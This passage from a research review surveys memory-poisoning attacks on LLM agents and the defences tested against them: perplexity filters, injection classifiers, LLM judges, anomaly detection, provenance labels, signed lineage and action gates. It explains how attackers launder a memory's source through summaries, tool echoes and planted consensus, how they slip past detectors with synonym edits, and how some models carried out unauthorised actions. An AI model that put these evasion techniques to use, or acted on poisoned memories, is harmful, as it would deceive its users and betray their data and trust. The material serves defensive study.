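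In the sleeper study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern with false memories about actions. In both studies, the model refused content with a visible risk, such as medical advice or an instruction to send files somewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still saved most of the false preferences and traits, which look harmless.

### Rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges

Some attacks use unnatural text that a simple statistical test can detect. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how unlikely a piece of text is, and discards anything that scores above a threshold. Wang, Chen and Yang tried this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their strictest threshold stopped AgentPoison completely and reduced MemPoison's success rate to 40%. But it also discarded harmless entries, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest threshold. Paraphrasing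 every entry and question also stopped AgentPoison, but MemPoison still succeeded 77–89% of the time.

Other screens look for signs of an attack in the content. Karunanidhi compared several of them with Aegis, an open-source memory layer that checks each entry in four stages and flags it if any stage does. Aegis first checks the entry's length, structure and encoding. It then looks for secrets such as passwords and payment-card numbers, which it tries to keep out of memory. Next, it uses a set of rules to search for typical injection phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Finally, a language model judges entries that come from an untrusted or unknown source, are going into shared memory, or triggered a warning from the rules.

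Karunanidhi tested their own product, Aegis, on 263 direct injections, 250 indirect injections and 339 harmless sentences from NotInject, a dataset of ordinary text containing words that often trigger injection detectors. The last column shows the false positive rate on the harmless sentences.

| Screen | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
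| Simple text patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis without the LLM judge | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| LLM Guard classifier | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

Two of the trained classifiers flagged 42.8% of the harmless sentences. If they screened notes for an agent's memory, a user who often discussed computer security could lose about two in five notes on the subject. On ordinary text without suspicious words, both classifiers flagged about 4%. Their results are almost identical on every dataset, which suggests that they share an underlying model and should not count as independent evidence.

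The rules flagged only 1.5% of the harmless sentences, but they also caught few attacks. Without the LLM judge, Aegis caught 155 of the 250 indirect injections, all because its secrets detector found strings in them that looked like passwords or access keys. The injection rules caught none, so an attacker who left out such strings would probably get past this part of the screen.

The LLM judge accounts for most of the full screen's success on direct injections. Used alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more attacks than Aegis did with the same model, at the same false positive rate. Aegis consults its judge only under certain conditions, which may explain the difference. The full screen caught 83.2% of indirect injections, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. Karunanidhi's abstract lists that result with a false positive rate of 1.5%, which is the rate for the version without the judge.

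These datasets contain ordinary prompt injections. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences on the memory attacks in their benchmark, MPBench. They divided the attacks into those with a strong signal, such as an explicit command or a message repeated many times, and those with a weak signal, such as a fabricated fact or a false record of past success. They then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning and tested them again.

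| Defence | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, adapted | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, adapted | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

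PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its judge, did best without adaptation but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Adaptation more than doubled PIGuard's detection of these attacks and cut CommandSans's false positives from 45.0% to 8.7%. However, no defence caught even half of the weak-signal attacks, with or without adaptation. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brings no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural, though their figures are more mixed than that.

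General knowledge can help a model detect some weak-signal attacks, though it wouldn't help with a wrong playlist count. In one of the benchmark's examples, a network guide describes re-entering credentials at an unfamiliar web address as standard procedure. The text gives the agent no command, but a model could identify it as suspicious using general knowledge about phishing.

### Combining checks into a trust score

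A screen can combine several checks that are weak on their own. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, built one that gives each entry a trust score between 0 and 1. Their agent answers questions about hospital records by writing database queries, and all staff share its memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who tries to plant a note redirecting one patient's number to another's. If this works, a doctor who asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data.

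The screen first looks for suspicious phrases in the request. After the agent answers, the screen checks whether the code is safe and relevant and whether the answer is correct. It also searches for wording that redirects patient numbers. Failed checks lower an entry's score, and the agent stores only entries that score highly enough.

Sunil and colleagues ran 101 poisoned queries with each of two models, using the same model as both the agent and its guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 entries reached the final scoring stage. None scored above 0.4, so the system rejected them all, including the harmless ones, and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 151 entries reached that stage and the system stored 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of these, 54 were poisoned and 28 were harmless.

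A different threshold would not have helped in the Gemini run, because the poisoned and harmless entries had the same score. The result is surprising because the phrase filter was supposed to look for the label "Knowledge:", which the stored poisoned entries contained. Using one model as both agent and guard may have contributed, since the same wording could persuade it in both roles.

The experiment also helped the screen by letting it check the agent's answers against the test data's correct answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Even so, the screen kept no memories in one run, and most of the memories it kept in the other were poisoned.

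### Detecting entries that are too close to the user's questions

MEMSAD, Gowda's anomaly detector, instead looks for entries that are unusually similar to users' questions, which can be a sign of poisoning. A memory system turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question. A poisoned entry's embedding must therefore be close to those of the questions it targets.

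The detector keeps a history H of recent questions. For a new entry c, it finds the highest cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two embeddings are, between the entry and any question q in the history:

s(c) = max cos(E(c), E(q)), over all q in H

Here E is the function that produces the embeddings. The defender first computes this score for a set of harmless entries, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. MEMSAD then rejects a new entry if

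s(c) > μ + κσ

where κ sets how strict the detector is. Gowda mostly used κ = 2. If harmless entries had a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the detector would reject anything above 0.40.

Gowda's main theorem concerns an attacker who gradually adjusts an entry's embedding to avoid detection. If embeddings have a fixed length and can vary smoothly, any small change that lowers the detector's score also lowers the entry's similarity to the closest question in the history, because the two are the same quantity. Gowda also proves a converse, that if a detector's score doesn't always rise with similarity, an attacker can move gradually to an entry that is closer to the question but gets a lower score.

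This gives the memory only limited protection, because an entry can become less similar to a question and still be among the top few results, especially if the store holds little else on the subject. The exact result also applies only to the score above. The version that Gowda tested averages this score with the entry's mean similarity to all the questions in the history, and its guarantee is weaker and needs a further assumption.

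A second result covers attacks that target a single question. It guarantees that MEMSAD will reject a poisoned entry if the entry is closer to that question than any harmless reference entry is, by more than κσ plus the error in setting the threshold. The question must also be in the history and fairly typical of it, a condition that an attacker who can influence the history can break. The guarantee doesn't cover a poisoned entry that is no closer to the question than an ordinary true one.

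Real attackers edit words, so they can change an entry only in discrete steps. Replacing a word with a synonym may barely move the entry's embedding. Gowda shows that if each replacement moves the embedding by at most ε, then r replacements change both the detector's score and the retrieval similarity by at most rε. In the experiments this limit was about 0.02, and a change of that size is enough to get an entry past the detector if its score was already near the threshold.

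To test this, Gowda simulated an attacker who knew the detector's settings and replaced about four or five words per entry. Between 80% and 100% of the poisoned entries avoided detection, depending on the attack, with no loss in retrieval. MEMSAD would have missed some of them even without the replacements. It caught 20% of the original entries from InjecMEM, an attack that needs only one interaction, and none after the replacements. An extended version that also compares letter patterns caught 60% of the original entries and 40% after the replacements.

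Gowda tested MEMSAD on a memory of 1,000 mostly invented entries. Without synonym replacement, it caught 40% of the poisoned entries from MINJA and flagged no harmless ones. It caught none of AgentPoison's entries under ordinary calibration, but caught all of them when Gowda calibrated it for questions containing the attack's trigger, which a defender would not usually know in advance.

The perfect detection rate in Gowda's abstract comes from a combination of checks that does not include MEMSAD. Half of the combined weight goes to a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that the defender adds to every legitimate entry. Gowda notes that the watermark fails when an agent's automatic storage bypasses the step where the defender decides what to mark.

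### Why plain false statements get through

Aegis, the memory system in the playlist experiment, screened all 360 plain false entries before storing them and refused none. The entries cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. They carried the "untrusted" label, which is one of the conditions for sending an entry to the LLM judge.

The screen let through all 360 false entries from this attack. If it had even a 1% chance of refusing each one independently, it would have let them all through only about 3% of the time. It did refuse 109 of 124,462 ordinary exchanges in the main LongMemEval test, mostly harmless discussions of software configuration that contained strings resembling passwords.

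Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not solve the problem, because the text of an entry generally doesn't show whether it is false. The poisoned playlist entry would be true for a user who really had 15 playlists. A screen based only on the text must treat both users' entries the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Getting both right would require each user's actual playlist count, and if that were available, the agent wouldn't need the memory.

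The argument is strongest for private facts like this one. An LLM judge could use general knowledge to reject a claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. It might also flag a harmful claim, as some models did with the false medical recommendation. But general knowledge doesn't include how many playlists a user has, which brand they prefer or where they keep their backups, and these are the things a personal assistant stores.

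A screen might also catch false entries by their style, without checking whether they are true. Karunanidhi's entries reused the wording of the test questions, and each set of three repeated the same claim. Nobody trained a classifier on these entries, but PIGuard's improvement after adaptation suggests that a classifier could learn some of the patterns in a particular attack. An attacker could then change the style. The experiment shows only that one screen missed one set of falsehoods, so the broader conclusion rests on the argument.

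MEMSAD might do better here than a screen that looks for instructions, because entries that copy a question's wording will be unusually similar to it. Gowda did not test plain falsehoods, though. The detector would also need a similar question in its history, and it might reject true, useful notes that directly answer common questions, because they are similar to those questions too.

### Checking claims against other information

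A screen can also compare a new entry with what the agent already remembers. If the agent has stored that the user has 20 playlists, a new entry of 15 playlists contradicts that, and the agent could refuse to save the new entry.

Facts about people change, so a screen that rejected every entry contradicting a stored one would block true updates. In LongMemEval, 78 of the 500 questions test whether an agent uses the latest version of something that has changed, and the agent needs those updates to answer them. But always accepting the newest version would let an attacker replace a true entry with a false one. If the false entry arrives first, the true one will look like the contradiction, and an entry on a new subject may have nothing to be compared with. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to ask the user, but it is weak evidence about which statement is false.

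An outside record is more reliable when the attacker cannot change it. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any redirection from one patient number to another against a fixed database before storing it. The hospital controls this database, which can show whether both numbers belong to the same patient. Similarly, a company directory could verify a colleague's new email address, and Spotify's own records could verify the number of playlists.

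The comparison has to test the claim the agent is about to store. Sunil and colleagues checked answers against correct data, but 54 poisoned entries still got perfect scores, possibly because the check covered the answer to the current question but not the redirection stored with it.

If a reliable record of a fact exists, the agent could also look the fact up each time instead of storing a copy. This would be simplest for facts that change often, such as a playlist count. Checking before storage makes more sense for stable facts that the agent uses often or that would be slow or impossible to look up later. Preferences and trusted destinations have no reliable record to check against, so the agent has to ask the user, which it can't reasonably do for every note it saves.

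### Candidates and typed memory

A screen usually has to accept or reject an entry immediately, but another design keeps new text as a candidate until it passes further checks. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) calls this typed memory promotion and includes it in a defence against malicious text that spreads from agent to agent. Before a summary written by the model can enter the trusted memory that the agent loads automatically, a gate checks whether it fits a schema, a fixed description of what an entry may contain, and searches it for injection patterns.

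Zha and Wang tested the defence on one agent framework, which they keep anonymous while its developers work on fixes. The gate rejected the malicious text in their memory candidates, and the full defence, which combines the gate with three other parts, blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say ordinary work continued as before. They do not report the number of attempts, the false positive rate or any test in which the attacker knew the schema.

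A schema helps more when its fields are narrow. If the field for the user's language accepts only items from a list, an attacker can't hide a command in it. A free-text field for "notes about the user" can contain a hidden command, so the gate has to rely on its search for injection patterns, which has the weaknesses seen in Aegis's rules. But making all the fields narrow would exclude many of the details that make an assistant's memory useful.

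Checking a value against a schema also doesn't show whether the value is true. A numeric field for playlists accepts both 15 and 20, and a field for the backup location accepts the attacker's address if it has the right format. For fields like these, the candidate stage helps mainly by delaying use of the new value. The agent can store a new address as a candidate, then ask the user or check a reliable record before promoting it. Typed fields make this more practical because the framework can require confirmation for payment details and backup locations but not for a favourite colour.

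The approver must also be independent of the candidate's author. In Zha and Wang's design, anything the model writes after reading untrusted content stays untrusted until something outside the model clears it, so the model can't approve its own summary. The framework can enforce this rule only if it has kept a record of what the model had read when it wrote the candidate.

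## Recording where a memory came from

True and false memory entries can have identical wording, so screening the text alone cannot always tell them apart. But they may have reached the agent through different channels or from different sources, and the framework can record this as each memory's provenance. For example, if it records that one address came from the user and another from a web page, it can let the agent send files to the first but not the second.

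The framework has to record a memory's source itself, based on the channel the text arrived on, because an attacker can write "confirmed by the user" on a web page. The record also has to stay with the information when the agent reworks it. In the customer-list attack Louck describes, a web page contains an instruction to send the list to the attacker. The agent saves the instruction in its own words and later follows its own note. Labeling that note "written by the agent" would be correct but would make it look safer than it is.

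### Signed entries and derivation graphs

MemLineage, the system built by Ouyang and Hou, signs each entry and records which earlier entries it came from. Every registered writer (the user, the agent and each approved tool) has a cryptographic key. When the framework stores an entry, it uses the writer's key to sign the text together with the writer's name, the time, the trust label and the list of earlier entries. If someone changes any of these later, the signature no longer matches and the framework discards the entry at retrieval. A separate log, which only allows additions, records every deletion.

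Signatures help against an attacker who can edit the memory store but does not have the keys. A malicious platform operator probably has the keys. Signatures also may not help against the Belief Poisoning Attack, in which the attacker adds a sentence to the agent's reflection. If that happens before signing, the framework signs the false sentence along with the rest.

A valid signature also shows only who wrote an entry. To record what the writer had read, MemLineage builds a derivation graph, which links each new entry to the older ones that were in the context window when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. Trust labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. A new entry c takes the worst label among its strongly linked parents p:

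trust(c) = max trust(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here τ is a threshold that the operator sets. In the customer-list case, the web page has label 3. The agent's note is strongly linked to the page, so the note gets label 3 too, as does any later summary of the note. The agent can still use the note to answer a question, but a gate blocks it from sending the list based on the note. Ouyang and Hou prove that the distrust persists through a chain of any length, provided that every link is above the threshold.

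The result depends on how the weights are set. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to every entry that was in context. It doesn't miss any influence that passed through the recorded context, but it also marks notes that a web page didn't influence, just because the agent had the page open. A second language model can instead estimate how much each parent contributed. This is more selective, but the model can underestimate a contribution, and an attacker may be able to manipulate the model. Ouyang and Hou also propose reading the weights from the main model's internal attention values, but this requires access to those values, and they have not yet tested it.

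A high threshold is less safe because more links fall below it, and MemLineage treats an entry with no strongly linked parent as trusted. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gave the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the weight before it. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the web page's label survived three successive summaries but was gone by the fifth, when the weight had dropped to about 0.22.

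For their main test, Ouyang and Hou ran scripted attacks without a live language model.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered source writes an entry | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned record enters under the agent's own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises untrusted text and saves the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

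The outcomes in the table are fixed, so they confirm that the program follows its rules but do not estimate how often an attack would work. Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with live models. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex made the unauthorised email call in 5 of 20 runs (25%). With MemLineage it never did, although with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 16%.

They then looked for ways past their own system and found three that worked at its default settings. An agent could write a note without recording its parent, an attacker could push the untrusted link below the threshold while trusted links stayed strong, or the text could lose its label after passing through enough summaries. Stricter settings blocked all three. One of these settings blocks any sensitive action that relies on an entry with no recorded parent. It also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which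 a user had directly stored an instruction to send an email, so the agent would have to ask the user to confirm that instruction.

A gate that checks an agent's actions can also apply distrust too widely. Ouyang and Hou built 13 test cases of legitimate actions, such as paying a bill, with untrusted text in the context. A gate that refused whenever it found such text blocked all 13. MemLineage's gate traces each argument of the tool call separately, and can replace an attacker's account number with the one from the trusted bill. It blocked every attacker-supplied value and still completed nine of the 13 actions.

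### Three ways to launder a source

Louck describes three ways to disguise a memory's source without forging a signature or breaking into the memory store. The customer-list attack uses one of them, the agent's own summary. The summary contains the attacker's instruction but is attributed to the agent, and if a judge finds little similarity between the summary and the web page, it will drop the link between them.

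Sometimes the software loses the source of a message before a model reads anything. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how nine open-source coding agents summarise long sessions to save space. Five first join all the messages into one plain text and mark each message's author in that text. Content in a file could imitate those marks, and in 87–100% of attempts the summary presented an approval invented by the attacker as the user's own. The other four agents keep each message's author in a separate field that a file cannot change, and the same attack never worked on them. The malicious text often reached their summaries, but the summaries named a document as its source.

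The difference between 87% and 0% came from how the programs pass messages to the model, which is easier to fix than a model's judgement. The software still has the user's real messages, so it can check the summary against them. One such check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate content. Telling the summarising model to beware of injected commands stopped only 13–25%. Dabirsiaghi explains that the summariser's job is to record what the user has asked for, and the attack succeeds when the model does that job faithfully.

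A trusted tool can obscure where information came from by repeating untrusted input. If the agent passes the web page to an approved translation service, the translation comes back from a trusted tool with the attacker's address still in it. An internal search engine can do the same if somebody has copied the page into the company's wiki. Authenticating the tool doesn't help, because the reply really did come from that tool.

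An attacker can also plant several items that appear to agree. If three web pages give the same backup address, a system that counts agreeing memories may accept it, even though one person wrote all three pages. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports such a failure in A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for memories that disagree with related ones. The FARMA attack added so many consistent forgeries that they became the consensus.

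### How often summaries launder, and a firewall against it

Xu and colleagues measured laundering by the model that writes memories. They count a memory as laundered if it presents outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. For example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow, and the stored memory describes this as the user's own workflow. In the first of two tasks, an agent reads outside content and a model condenses it into a memory. In the second, the agent receives that memory and may take a high-risk action that the user has not authorised.

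They kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that wrote the memories. The prompt told that model to write helpful notes and did not mention tracking sources. The first pair of columns covers 30 invented attacks, and the second covers 96 adapted from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection.

| Memory writer | Invented: laundered | Invented: attack succeeded | AgentDojo: laundered | AgentDojo: attack succeeded |
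|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86.7% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 5.2% |

All six models nearly always erased the source when summarising, but summarising also made some attacks less effective. Every attack succeeded when the agent stored the original text instead. Xu and colleagues argue that a low success rate does not make such memories safe, because the agent may still treat them as the user's wishes in a later task. The models in the table are small by current standards. In a further 1,046 scenarios built from the records of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, every attack succeeded when the agent had no defence, but the study did not include memories written by a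 frontier model.

Their defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, stores the source as metadata that the memory-writing model cannot change. It ranks sources from unknown, through external content, trusted tools and the user's history, up to content the user has confirmed and the system itself. Each claim in a memory can have no more authority than the least trusted source behind it:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(source), over all sources that support the claim

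Only a confirmation that the platform itself has recorded can raise this limit, and it must match the user, the target and the kind of action. Before a tool call, the firewall finds the memories that supplied the call's arguments and takes the lowest rank among them. External content is enough to justify a search. Opening a saved workflow requires support from the user's history, while sending, deleting, buying and changing a password require the user's confirmation. In the customer-list case, the address has the rank of external content no matter who wrote the note, so the transfer fails.

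Removing parts of the system showed that it needs both the metadata and the gate. Searching ordinary summaries for signs of their origin did not reduce the attacks, because those signs were gone. Prompting the memory writer to mention its sources did no better by itself. Without the gate, attacks using memories from Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3 8B still succeeded in at least 96.7% of the invented cases. The gate without the metadata stopped all of those attacks, but also every confirmed legitimate action.

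With both parts in place, no attack succeeded and every confirmed legitimate action went through in the main tests. The design of the tests guarantees much of this, because the firewall requires a confirmation and a case counts as harmless if the user has confirmed the action and malicious if not. In the largest test, with 3,680 web pages, a program that read only the confirmation field would have scored perfectly.

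Xu and colleagues' tests with damaged metadata are more informative. When 20% of the memories had lost their source, the firewall still stopped every attack, but the share of legitimate actions it allowed fell to 81%. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks succeed, and marking 10% of risky actions as read-only let 11.2% succeed. False labels therefore let in attacks roughly in proportion to how many labels are false, whereas missing labels only inconvenience the user by blocking some legitimate actions.

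### Fixing authority when the memory is written

Louck's design, TMA-NM, also fixes a memory's authority by its origin, but it gives outside information a way to justify an action without asking the user each time. The letters stand for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the authority it gives to a memory. If D(x) is the authority of memory x, and L is any sequence of the three kinds of laundering, a non-malleable defence must satisfy

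D(L(x)) ≤ D(x)

for every memory and every such sequence.

When an item is written to memory, the TMA-NM framework labels it as coming from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted external source. Content from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action. The agent's own notes may inform an action, and untrusted content has no authority over actions.

Everything derived from untrusted content is also untrusted, including the agent's summaries and the output of any tool that received untrusted input. The translation service's reply is untrusted because the service received the web page as input. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted.

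When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as a payment, a change of settings or a data transfer, the gate makes these checks in order:

1. It reads the value that matters for security from the tool call, such as the payee or the recipient.
2. It looks for retrieved untrusted memories that supplied this value. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. It counts the independent trusted sources that support the value. If there are at least two, it allows the action.
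4. It looks for an unused authorisation from the user for this exact action. If there is one, it uses it up and allows the action.
5. Otherwise it refuses.

In the customer-list case, the gate takes the recipient's address from the proposed transfer and traces it to the note, which is untrusted because it came from the web page. If the company's own registry and its backup provider both list the address, the transfer can go ahead. Otherwise, the user has to approve sending to that address. Agreement among three web pages doesn't count as confirmation, because none of them is a trusted source.

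The user's authorisation covers a particular tool, value and amount, and works once. If an attacker swaps the payee after the user has approved a payment, the authorisation no longer matches the payment. This does not ensure that people look closely at what they are approving. TMA-NM also records all its decisions in a log where any later change can be detected, which helps with investigations but does not block anything.

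### The three theorems

Louck checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. The model had three memory slots and up to two sessions. An action counted as a violation if an untrusted item justified it without either two trusted sources or the user's authorisation.

The first theorem is that a gate is unsafe if it decides from a memory's content or from a derivation link that rewording can alter. TLC found a three-step counterexample in which an untrusted item enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the gate allows the action. The second theorem is that recording the origin when a memory is written is necessary, because a violation becomes reachable when this recording is switched off. The third theorem is that TMA-NM's rules are sufficient, and TLC found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

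A real agent has far more than three slots and two sessions, so Louck also used TLC to confirm that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, and argued by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of memories and sessions. Louck acknowledges that the general case does not yet have a fully machine-checked proof.

The proofs cover the rules but assume the hardest part of implementing them, which is tracking where a memory came from after it has been paraphrased. In the formal model, paraphrasing changes an item's content and links but not its origin label. A real agent writes a new note when it paraphrases, so the framework has to work out which earlier items influenced the note before it can pass on their untrusted status. MemLineage needs its derivation graph for the same purpose.

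The simplest solution is to distrust everything the agent writes after it has read something untrusted. MemLineage's weight-of-1 setting comes close to this, and it kept the label through summaries in Ouyang and Hou's own test. The first theorem is therefore a problem for lineage systems whose links an attacker can weaken or remove, but much less of a problem for this setting.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes an even more cautious policy, with its own proof of safety. A session becomes untrusted once the agent reads outside content or retrieves an untrusted memory, and anything the agent saves afterward is permanently labeled untrusted. During an untrusted session, the agent cannot use tools that send data out. This avoids having to judge which memory influenced which action. But an assistant under this policy could not read an email and reply to it in the same session, because reading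 email makes the session untrusted.

### Results across eight models

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies, including gpt-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The direct attack uses untrusted content as it arrived, and the laundering figure averages the results for the three kinds of laundering. The last two columns cover legitimate actions based on outside information, with and without support from two trusted sources.

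| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundering succeeded | Supported actions allowed | Unsupported actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped the direct attack completely but did not reduce the success of laundered ones. Lineage failed against summaries and tool echoes but withstood planted agreement. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts of each kind, so its true failure rate on these scenarios is probably below 2%.

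TMA-NM's 100% score on legitimate actions covers only those with two trusted sources. When an action lacked that support, TMA-NM always stopped to ask the user, even if the action was harmless. Louck regards this as correct behaviour but has not measured how often ordinary tasks have two independent sources. A company may be able to check a supplier's bank details both in its own registry and with the bank, but a personal assistant that reads a friend's new address in an email may have no second source.

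In a separate study on the same models, Louck removed one part of the defence at a time. Without the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, at 22–44% depending on how the attacker disguised the instruction. Without the route by which trusted sources can approve outside information, no attack succeeded, but utility fell from 96% to 77% because the agent could no longer act on legitimate outside information. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rate nor utility.

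Lineage systems must also either allow or refuse an action when the evidence about the origin of the memory behind it is inconclusive. Louck tested both defaults on three models. Allowing such actions let through 78% of the attacks that used a summary to hide a memory's origin. Refusing them stopped all of those attacks, but it also blocked every legitimate action with an inconclusive history, and 74% of the tool-echo attacks still succeeded. Neither default can stop tool-echo attacks, because their link to the trusted tool is real.

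Louck also tested whether a better-tuned content detector could match TMA-NM. A language model scored each memory from 0 to 100 for how malicious it looked, and Louck varied the score at which the system would block it. The test used three models, with 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Laundered attacks that succeeded (of 81) | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) |
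|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | All |
| 100 | 45 | All |

No setting was both safe and useful. The only one that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and the one that let through three attacks allowed only a third of legitimate actions. This is better evidence against content detection than the 68% in the main comparison, because the content defence in that comparison was a fixed rule that approved any harmless-looking memory, and laundered memories are designed to look harmless. But the sweep tested only one judging method on 27 legitimate cases, so other detectors may not face the same trade-off.

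In other tests, Louck connected TMA-NM to the memory product Mem0. The agent carried out the attacker's action in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it. The labels survived Mem0's rewriting because TMA-NM keeps them in its own records. TMA-NM also blocked all 1,152 attempts from four attacks that other researchers had published. These attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time against an undefended agent.

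### What the zero depends on

TMA-NM's guarantee assumes that every item gets the correct label when it enters. The framework can reliably label a typed message or an authenticated tool's output, but outside text also reaches agents through the user. If a user clicked one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, TMA-NM would label the button's text as the user's and let it justify actions. People also paste in text they haven't read. A framework can give attached files a separate label, but it can't always distinguish pasted words from typed ones.

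The approved list of tools is another weak point. The translation service's output is untrusted because the attacker's text is one of its inputs. The internal search engine receives only a harmless query about backups, so if it is on the approved list, its answer counts as trusted even though the attacker's page is already in its index. The list therefore has to exclude any tool whose data outsiders can influence, which could rule out email search, shared documents and many customer databases.

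Louck argues that requiring two trusted sources limits the damage if one of them is compromised. In a test on three models, a single compromised source could not get a malicious value approved, while two compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources stopped them. Two compromised sources that shared an upstream provider also failed, because TMA-NM counted them as one.

This protection applies only when the value first came from an untrusted memory. If a compromised tool itself supplies the false payee, the value has a trusted label, so the gate finds no untrusted memory behind it and allows the payment at the second check, before counting sources. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk, and the order of the checks makes that risk larger than one would expect from the two-source rule.

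The comparison with other defences is weaker evidence than the results for TMA-NM itself, because Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, and wrote the rules that stand in for the competing systems. The information-flow defence represents systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which track how data may be used within a session. Louck modelled it as trusting everything in long-term memory, so it performed exactly the same as no defence. Its 84% and 68% result from that assumption and don't show how CaMeL or FIDES would perform if their developers extended the labels to stored memories. Louck also assumed in the lineage rule that laundering removes the link, so it is unsurprising that the results closely match the theorems.

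The attackers who knew about TMA-NM also followed scripts. They added false statements, such as a claim that the bank had confirmed a payment, to untrusted content. TMA-NM ignores such statements because it decides authority without reading the content. A more resourceful attacker would target the labels, the list of trusted tools or the step that traces a value to its source. In one of the supporting studies, that step matched text, and Louck notes that an attacker could evade it by disguising the value. An attacker might also split an address across several harmless-looking memories and leave the model to put it together.

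*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* presents a defence called SENTINEL, which combines origin labels with a check for typical signs of forged reasoning. It failed against an attacker that adapted to it. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), an automated attacker with access to the list of signs used a language model to reword its forgeries, and SENTINEL then gave no protection on any model tested. The same method would not work on TMA-NM, which does not look for such signs, but no comparable attacker has yet searched for TMA-NM's weak points.

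The guarantee also covers only actions, so an untrusted memory can still shape what the agent tells its user. Louck reports that this influence remained high under every defence, including TMA-NM. The intended remedy is to show the source alongside the answer. That may be enough when the user can easily check the claim, but people often ask an assistant for advice because they can't judge the matter themselves.

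An assistant that recommends medicines, investments or suppliers may never make a tool call that a gate could stop, because the person is the one who acts on the advice. The plain false entries in Karunanidhi's playlist experiment did harm only through answers, so an action gate would not have prevented any of it.

*PerMIT* (2026) describes a stricter design that could handle some of these cases. The model cannot read an untrusted memory and receives only an opaque reference to it. To release the memory, the system displays the exact text for confirmation, then stores the confirmed words as a new trusted entry and leaves the original untrusted. In principle, this keeps an unconfirmed falsehood out of the model's answers as well as its actions. But someone or something must decide whether each statement is true before the agent can use it, and the user will not know whether much of what an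 assistant reads is true. An assistant that has to use unconfirmed memories can still give them less weight than trusted ones.

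## Weighing and comparing memories at retrieval

A memory system that keeps unconfirmed entries has to weigh them each time it answers a question. It can rank trusted entries higher, or compare the retrieved entries and drop those that disagree with the rest. It can also store a probability for each claim and adjust it according to the reliability of each new report. These methods can reduce the influence of a plain falsehood that got past a content screen, because they don't depend on the entry looking malicious.

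### Ranking by similarity and trust

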